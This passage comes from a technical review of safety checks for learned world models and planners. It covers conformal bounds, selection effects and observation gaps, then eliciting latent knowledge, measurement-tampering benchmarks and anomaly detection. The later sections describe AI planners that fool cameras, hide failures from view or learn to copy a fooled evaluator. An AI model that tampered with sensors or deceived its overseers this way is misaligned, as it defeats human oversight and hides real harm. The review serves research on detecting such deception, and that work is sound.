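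The method represents each region of states as a star set, which is a centre plus a weighted sum of direction vectors whose weights satisfy linear inequalities. A linear network layer maps one star set exactly to another. For nonlinear layers, the software calculates a slightly larger set that is guaranteed to contain every possible output. Repeating this through the decoder, the controller and the known equations of motion gives a reachable set for each of 20 steps, which contains every state the modelled system could be in at that step.

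The reachable sets describe a system that sees decoded pictures. To cover the system with the actual camera, Geng and colleagues used conformal prediction. They ran both systems from the same random starting states and recorded the largest difference between the two trajectories in each run:

δ = max ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖₁, over t from 0 to 20,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the differences in all coordinates. With k runs and a permitted failure probability α, the bound Δ is the r-th smallest of these values, where r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉. For example, with 99 runs and α = 0.05, it is the 95th smallest. A new run from the same distribution stays within Δ at all 20 steps with a probability of at least 95%.

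This bound replaces eₜ and doesn't require knowing K, a or b. Geng and colleagues then widened the reachable set by Δ and tested whether it still lay inside the goal region. The next table gives their bounds at the 95% level. A starting cell counts as good if all 100 sampled runs from it reached the goal.

| Task | Δ, GAN with random inputs | Δ, deterministic decoder | Good cells verified without Δ | Good cells verified with Δ |
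|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.472 | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| MountainCar | 0.054 | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

With the deterministic decoder, the method never verified a bad cell, with or without the measured error Δ. But in CartPole, adding Δ made it reject most of the good cells. The pole may tilt by up to 12 degrees, and Δ removes 0.093 radians (about 5.3 degrees) on each side, so the calculated tilt has to stay below about 6.7 degrees. Geng and colleagues explain that small errors grow quickly in this task.

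The 95% is an average over starting states. If those states are spread evenly over CartPole's 3,600 cells, all the failures could fall in the same 180 cells, and a robot that always started there would have no protection. The "real" system was itself a simulator that rendered the camera images.

The theorem widens the reachable set at every step, but the software widened only the last one. This is enough to check whether the system ends up in the goal region, but checking that it never touches an obstacle along the way requires widening all 20 sets.

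### Bounding the error in latent space

Both of these methods need the equations of motion. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) learns the dynamics too, from only pictures and actions. Its world model is a variant of LeWorldModel without a decoder. In the tasks with safety rules, each latent has only 5 to 12 numbers, and the model also includes how much each number changed since the previous picture.

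Conformal prediction supplies the bound on the prediction error. For each calibration transition, they encoded the real next picture and subtracted the model's prediction. They scored this error vector v by

r = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v,

where the matrix Σ describes the directions in which errors are usually large. All error vectors with a score below the conformal limit q form an ellipsoid. To cover a plan of T steps with failure probability δ, they calculate q for a failure probability of δ/T per step. For ten steps and 10% overall, that is 1% per step.

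The planner then calculates a tube around the planned latents, which is the set of latents the robot could reach if every step's error stayed inside its ellipsoid. It also plans how to correct the actions when the robot leaves the planned path. These corrections can keep the tube much narrower than the drift bound above, which assumes no corrections.

The theorem states that the encoded latents of the real system stay inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. It covers only the latents. The proof relies on a linear approximation of the dynamics near the plan and has no separate term for the approximation error.

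A trained classifier links the latents to real constraints. Nath and colleagues rendered pictures of allowed and forbidden robot positions in a simulator, encoded them, and trained a small network to score safer latents higher. They then calibrated its threshold on held-out forbidden examples. At most a chosen share of new forbidden pictures should score above the threshold, if those pictures come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. The planner requires the whole tube to score above the threshold.

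The last condition is easy to break. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of the forbidden pictures, all from a thin strip at the edge of the forbidden region. If a planner takes the shortest route around an obstacle, most of its violations will be in that strip, and the classifier could miss nearly all of them.

In simulated tests with 35 combinations of start and goal per task, the calibrated tubes improved safety considerably. The comparison planner used the same constraints without a tube:

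| Task | Rule | Safe trials, with tubes | Safe trials, without tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, a two-joint arm | second joint stays out of a folded position | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | gripper stays below 9 cm | 94% | 31% |
| Rope held by two arms | rope passes over a bump | 100% | 69% |

These rates are a weak test of the theorem. With no violations in 35 trials, the true violation rate could still be about 8%. For the rope, Nath and colleagues set the permitted failure probability to 0.4. Even if that applies to the whole plan, the theorem guarantees containment in only 60% of cases, so the perfect result must be partly due to the conservative way the method combines its bounds. They also tested the rope task on real robot arms, but with the planner that has no safety constraints.

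One could build the same link with a decoder by decoding latents into positions and calibrating the error in metres.

### What changes when a planner chooses

Conformal prediction assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from one source. A plan drawn at random can meet this condition, but one that a planner picks as the best of many usually doesn't.

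Suppose 5% of candidate plans have a prediction error above the conformal bound. In some of them the model has lost an obstacle and predicts a shortcut through it, which makes the plan look excellent. In the extreme case, every plan with an excessive error scores better than every accurately predicted one. If the errors are independent, the planner picks a plan outside the bound whenever the candidates include at least one:

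| Candidates | Chance that the chosen plan exceeds the bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

If the scores were unrelated to the model's errors, the chance would stay at 5% for any number of candidates. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains why this is unlikely. Whatever search method it uses, a planner that minimizes a learned cost keeps returning to action sequences whose cost the model underestimates. This explanation fits the door experiment of Tian and colleagues, in which further search lowered the predicted cost but fewer plans succeeded.

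*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, warns that if people follow up only cases with a high predicted value, the bounds may hold far less often than the nominal rate for those cases. A planner needs the bound to hold with the stated probability given that the case was selected, a stronger property that *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines.

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how quickly a bound fails when a robot's actions change. They used a released DINO-WM model and 192 recorded transitions of a real robot arm, and calibrated a 90% bound on the model's one-step latent error. They kept the model fixed, but calibrated on a sample that favoured small arm movements and tested on one that favoured large movements, where the model made larger errors.

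Their remedy is to reweight the calibration data. Each transition counts in proportion to

w = (how often it occurs in use) / (how often it occurs in calibration).

Suppose 95 of 100 calibration transitions are small movements with an error of 1 cm and five are large ones with an error of 3 cm. The ordinary 90% bound is 1 cm. If a new planner makes large movements half of the time, this bound holds in only 50% of cases. With reweighting, the five large movements carry half of the weight and the bound rises to 3 cm. This bound depends heavily on those five transitions, and the 100 weighted examples provide only about as much information as 19 equally weighted ones.

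| Strength of the shift | Ordinary bound holds | Reweighted bound holds | Effective number of examples, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| weak | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| medium | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| strong | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

A classifier trained to distinguish calibration transitions from those encountered in use produced the weights in this table, so the method doesn't require the outcomes of the new actions. Capping each weight at five raised the effective number of examples under the strong shift from 73 to 125, but the bound then held in only 83.8% of cases.

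The experiment's conditions favoured reweighting. Mittal and Gupta created the shift themselves, it depended on a single number, and every transition could occur in both calibration and testing. The experiment also did not involve a planner, which may choose actions that never occur in the calibration data, and no weight can make up for missing examples. Mittal and Gupta also limit their guarantee to single steps. Over several steps, the new actions change which states the robot visits, so the weights have to correct for states as well as actions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that such weights are difficult to calculate, especially in high-dimensional spaces, and that this has limited the practical use of these methods.

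Engineers can also calibrate on the plans that the planner chooses. They would run the complete planner in many situations, carry out the chosen plans, and calculate the bound only from the errors on those plans, much as the textbook recommends for selected cases. Some of these plans may be unsafe, so the trials need a simulator or a protected test area. The bound also goes out of date once engineers apply it, because it changes the required clearance and the planner then chooses different plans, which may have different errors.

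*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with this circularity by limiting each change. After an update from policy πⱼ to πⱼ₊₁, it widens the safety radius by

M = β · ‖πⱼ₊₁ − πⱼ‖∞,

where the norm is the largest change in the policy and β limits how strongly such a change can affect the prediction error. If the old radius is 20 cm, β is 0.5 m and the policy changes by 0.1, the new radius is 25 cm. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) instead divides the states into regions, calculates a bound for each, and widens it according to the region's size and how fast the error can change within it. Both replace exchangeability with an assumed limit on sensitivity, and as with the decoder's K, somebody has to establish that limit.

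### Accrediting the world model first

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a generative world model must be accredited before its verdicts count as safety evidence. Engineers can validate a conventional simulator against physics and then use it to test an untrusted driving policy. When a generative world model serves as the simulator, the simulator is itself learned and unverified. It has also been trained mostly on the actions of human drivers, while the policy under test may choose others. The authors call this the action-coverage gap.

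They adapt existing standards for safety-critical simulation into five levels. A model must meet each level before it can claim the next:

| Level | Required evidence | Value of the model's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | realistic, stable video | none |
| L1 | different actions lead to correspondingly different futures | none yet, because the futures may be wrong |
| L2 | a declared range of conditions and a time limit, and refusal outside them | valid within that range |
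| L3 | a way to tell the model's failures from the policy's | failures outside the range can be traced |
| L4 | measured agreement between simulated and real outcomes | safety evidence within the range |

Oefinger and colleagues compared Vista with a newer driving model, Epona, on 400 clips to show that realism can't stand in for the higher levels. Each clip came with a commanded path, and a separate network estimated the path the car took in the generated video.

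| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance (lower means more realistic) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Video shows the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time until that average exceeds 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video was more realistic on this measure, but Epona followed commands better. A developer who picks the most realistic model may therefore get one that responds less accurately to actions, though two models are too few to tell how often the rankings differ.

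The time limits are lenient for a safety check. The 1.8 m limit is half a lane, and it applies to the distance from the commanded path averaged over all clips and all moments up to the time limit. Because this average grows roughly in proportion to time, the distance at the time limit is about twice as large, or 3.4 m for both models. The derivation above would require at least that much clearance, and more for clips that are worse than average. The distance also measures only how well the video follows the command, not whether the surrounding traffic behaves realistically. Oefinger and colleagues therefore place this result at only one part of L2 and leave open whether the five levels are sufficient.

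L4 in particular may require too little. If ten driving policies each had a simulated collision rate exactly a tenth of their real one, the correlation would be perfect and the simulator would rank the policies correctly, yet it would miss nine out of ten collisions. A safety case would also need the false safe rate, measured in real trials.

### Which claim each method supports

| Method | Claim it supports | Main conditions |
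|---|---|---|
| Rule applied to the decoded output | output claim | the check finds the relevant objects in the output |
| Rule plus a bound on decoder error | rollout claim | the bound holds for every state that could produce the latent |
| Rule plus bounds on decoder error and drift | world claim, at the predicted moments | ε, K, a and b hold along the whole plan |
| Generator joined to controller, Katz and colleagues | world claim for one fixed controller | the generator can produce every picture the camera will take; the equations of motion are right |
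| Star sets with a conformal bound, Geng and colleagues | world claim with a chosen probability, tested at the final step | same controller and same distribution of starting states as in calibration |
| Latent tubes, Nath and colleagues | none alone; with the calibrated classifier, an approximate world claim | the planner's errors and violations resemble the calibration examples |
| Reweighted bounds, Mittal and Gupta | none alone; they limit the error of one latent step | calibration data include the planner's actions; the weights are accurate |
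| Accreditation at L4, Oefinger and colleagues | world claim on average, not for a single plan | the situation lies within the declared range |

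## Can a decoded future look safe when the world is not?

Even if a world model predicts every future camera picture perfectly, a safety check on those pictures can pass a plan that ends in an accident, because the check only covers what the camera will show, which may not include the hazard. For example, a robot with one forward-facing camera might plan to reverse towards a staircase. Until the robot falls, the decoded pictures would correctly show the room receding and the clearance ahead growing, but not the stairs behind it.

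### Rules on observations and rules on the world

Let g be the sensor, which turns the true state x into an observation o = g(x). The safety predicate φ tests x, but a check on decoded pictures has to use some rule ψ(o) instead. The two agree everywhere only if

ψ(g(x)) = φ(x) for every state x.

Such a ψ exists exactly when no safe state produces the same observation as an unsafe one. Suppose a picture of a pan of wax is consistent with temperatures above and below a safety limit, and the wax is too hot in 10% of the cases that produce this picture. A check that passes the picture is wrong in those 10%, and a check that rejects it raises a false alarm in the other 90%. A better decoder can't improve on this. The margin bounds of the previous section can cover the hidden temperature only if the margin is so large that the check rejects the picture.

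The observation o can also include earlier pictures and actions. A robot that records how long the pan has been on the hotplate can infer more about the pan's temperature than it could from a single picture.

### Melting wax and pouring rice

Kim and colleagues tested both gaps described earlier on a real robot arm. In the test of the estimation gap, where observations don't reveal whether the rule is violated now, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. They trained one Dreamer model on colour pictures and another on colour and infrared pictures, then trained a latent safety filter for each. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20.

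To measure how much a picture X reveals about the safety label Y, they estimated

I(Y; X) / H(Y),

where I is the mutual information and H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the picture. A value of 0 means that the picture reveals nothing, and 1 means that it settles the question. Colour pictures scored 0.22 and infrared pictures 0.80. These are lower bounds, because they depend on how well a linear readout can use the pictures. The readout's plain accuracy made the gap look much smaller, at 87% for colour and 97% for infrared.

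Unexpectedly, the colour-only model predicted violations in far more safe cases than the model with infrared did (17% compared with less than 1% over 16-step rollouts). It missed about as many actual violations (18% compared with 20%). In one recording, it wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax. A filter trained on such forecasts is unlikely to learn to lift the pan, which probably explains much of the filter's failure.

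To fix this, Kim and colleagues trained a third model that received only colour pictures but had to reconstruct the infrared ones too. The F1 score in the table measures the quality of the forecasts. Wax counted as overheated if its infrared brightness was above 0.75.

| Input while acting | Pictures reconstructed in training | Information about safety | F1 | Pan lifted | Brightness when the filter intervened |
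|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | colour | 0.22 | 0.899 | 15% | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| colour and infrared | both | 0.85 | 0.986 | 100% | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| colour | both | 0.15 | 0.943 | 100% | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The extra training apparently taught the model that lifting the pan cools the wax, but it did not add information about the current temperature. The filter therefore responded correctly but at widely varying temperatures, often much earlier than necessary.

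An engineer could also apply the 72°C rule directly to the infrared picture that this model decodes, but that picture is a guess. If a colour picture fits 66°C and 76°C equally well, a decoder trained on squared error will show about 71°C. The check would pass even though the wax is too hot half the time.

In the test of the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill, but it couldn't show beforehand whether the bottle held anything. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model assigned a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

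Kim and colleagues addressed this with a stricter threshold. They applied conformal prediction to the failure probabilities that each model had predicted for the 50 spills, and set the threshold so that at most 12% of future spills should be given a probability below it. The threshold was 0.02 for colour alone and 0.24 with touch. If a planned movement's predicted failure probability reached the threshold, the arm stayed still.

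| Bottle | Arm poured, colour only | Arm poured, colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| full | 14% | 14% |
| empty | 18% | 60% |

Both versions spilled at close to the intended rate, but the colour-only version did so by refusing nearly everything, because it treated full and empty bottles almost alike. The guarantee holds only if new spills resemble the 50 in the calibration data.

In both tasks, the researchers knew which quantity was missing. Engineers who write a state vector by hand can include temperature and track their uncertainty about it. A latent world model learns its variables from the observations, so a quantity that no sensor registers may be missing from the latent state, and nothing in the decoded pictures would indicate this.

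### Avoiding the sight of failure

Kim and colleagues also built a simulation in which a vehicle starts on a hot disc and must leave before it overheats. The colour images show burn damage only after the vehicle has left the disc. The filter with infrared drove the vehicle off in time, but the colour-only filter stopped it on the disc, where it overheated while the images showed no burn damage.

The researchers designed the pictures to produce this behaviour, but the cause is general. If training penalizes visible failures, a policy can improve its score either by preventing failures or by keeping them out of view. In a related result, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that when people give feedback based on partial observations, training favours the policies that look best to them, which may not be the policies that do best.

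Checking decoded pictures creates the same incentive for a planner. If a robot can turn its camera, a plan that points the camera away from a person passes the check because the person no longer appears in the predicted pictures.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment about an extreme version of this problem. An AI system protects a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate examples of predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then looks for the actions whose predicted footage the second model rates highest.

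Many of these plans are too complicated for people to understand. One of them might let a robber take the diamond while a screen in front of the camera shows an intact vault. The predicted footage shows the diamond on its pedestal, so the plan gets a good rating.

If a screen in front of the camera shows a diamond while the real pedestal is empty, a decoded picture of the diamond correctly predicts the footage. A decoder that drew the empty pedestal would have a larger training loss. Further training on footage therefore makes the decoder reproduce the reassuring picture more accurately, and a more thorough search makes the planner more likely to find a plan that produces it.

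Christiano and colleagues argue that the information people need is probably somewhere in the model, because the model has to represent the tampering in some form to predict what the camera will show. Eliciting latent knowledge means training a model to report such facts. The argument is stronger for the tampering than for the theft. Once the screen is up, the footage is the same whether or not the robber takes the diamond, so a loss on footage doesn't train the model to keep track of the theft.

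### What a decoder learns from human labels

An obvious remedy is to train a second decoder to output whether the diamond is present, using labels from people who watch the recordings. Christiano and colleagues describe two decoders that this training could produce: a *direct translator*, which outputs what the model's latent state represents, and a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would conclude from the recordings.

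Suppose people label 1,000 recordings, and in 20 of them a trick fools both the camera and the person. Assume that the latent state represents the truth in every case. The table counts how often each decoder disagrees with its training labels:

| Training labels | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| all 1,000, with the 20 mistakes | 20 | 0 |
| only the 980 correct ones | 0 | 0 |
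| all 1,000, with the 20 corrected | 0 | 20 |

If the labels include the mistakes, training favours the human simulator. Discarding every doubtful recording leaves data that both decoders fit equally well, so training could produce either one, and that decoder may fail the first time a plan fools a person. Training favours the direct translator only with corrected labels, and correcting them requires somebody to find out what really happened.

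*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of the first two cases. It represents training as a causal diagram in which the feedback can depend only on what the evaluator observes. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every agent that earns the best possible feedback under all conditions copies the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that doesn't favour any of the equally successful agents over the others may still produce one that copies the evaluator.

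This second theorem shows that such training can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't give a probability of failure. It also doesn't rule out methods that use more than the agent's answers, such as examining its internal computation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a model that must express its reasoning about hidden variables as statements in ordinary language and is penalized for inconsistent probabilities. The paper describes this as a partial mitigation because it covers only what the model can put into words.

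### More sensors and better labels

More sensors reduce the number of different states that look the same. The infrared camera did this for the wax, and a rear camera would do it for the reversing robot. Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors, including cameras pointed at each other, but they don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently capable planner might fool them all, and they consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. This objection is weaker for today's robots. Hot wax does not adapt to an infrared camera, so a suitable sensor is the most direct solution for hazards that the planner cannot hide.

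Labels from a simulator correspond to the last row of the table, because the simulator contains the true state whatever its virtual camera shows. JEPA-Shield's mask decoder and the readout that detects a collision before the video model renders it were both trained on such labels. Engineers can add glare, dirt, frozen frames and hidden obstacles and label each case correctly, but the simulator contains only the hazards and tricks its builders thought of.

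Christiano and colleagues found a similar limit when they considered having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the recordings. These labels would expose a decoder that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that copies the best conclusion people could draw from the footage after considering every trick they can think of. Such a decoder would still miss tampering based on physics that people don't understand. This is a deliberate worst case, because they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure, however unlikely.

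Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas among 197 proposals for solving the problem. One idea uses a series of scenarios in which a robber puts up the screen faster and faster, until it appears entirely between two frames. A human simulator's answer then jumps from "absent" to "present", while a direct translator's answer stays "absent". Training could therefore penalize decoders whose answers jump when the latent state barely changes. But a small change in the latent state can also represent a large change in the world, and then the penalty would fall on the direct translator.

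### Tests on tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) made the thought experiment testable. In one of its four datasets, short programs put a diamond in a virtual vault, and a robber and a protector then change the vault's contents. Three measurements report the hardest object, the shiniest object and a printed list of contents. In some programs the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness and a few altered functions keep all three measurements positive.

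The 5,000 trusted examples contain no tampering. In 10% of the 20,000 untrusted examples, every measurement indicates that the diamond is present when it is gone. Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to distinguish diamonds that were present from those that only appeared to be, without using the true labels.

One of their methods uses failed tampering. If some measurements are positive and others negative, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers train a readout to recognize such cases from the model's internal state, then apply it to cases where all measurements are positive. Several sensors are therefore useful even when a planner can fool them all, as long as it sometimes fools only some of them.

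Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. The readout for failed tampering did best on a dataset of stories about an AI system that may deceive its auditors, but it was far from perfect. On a more realistic task, recognizing faulty programs that pass all their tests, no method came close to a readout trained on the true labels.

More recent methods have made some progress. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) train several classifiers that agree on the labelled examples but disagree confidently on some unlabelled ones. In the vault, one classifier might learn to detect whether the diamond is there, and another whether the measurements are positive. Their method was competitive on the tampering benchmark without access to measurements from the untrusted examples.

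Engineers still need a few true labels from the new situations to select the right classifier. A cautious safety check could instead reject a plan whenever any classifier returns "unsafe", but this would cause more false alarms. The method also needs a lower limit for how often the classifiers should disagree. In tests on image and text datasets, it performed poorly when the real rate of disagreement was below that limit.

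Another approach looks for unusual computation inside the model. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests explaining why the model normally predicts a diamond on camera, namely that the diamond stays in place and reflects light. A detector would then test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction under a new plan. Finding such explanations for large networks is an unsolved problem.

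Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, tested simpler statistical detectors. They trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. They fitted the detectors to the models' internal activity on easy questions with correct answers, then tested whether the detectors flagged uses of the faulty rule on harder questions. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, where many results on tasks other than arithmetic were close to chance. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

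In these experiments, researchers created the misleading cases, and no planner searched for them. The Alignment Research Center has proposed a test that is closer to the world-model setting. A robot moves coloured rocks and a diamond around a grid monitored by two cameras and a pressure plate, and a robber arrives after 200 steps. A model predicts the sensor readings, and the detector has to distinguish plans that trap the robber from plans that put a diamond-coloured rock in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight on the plate.
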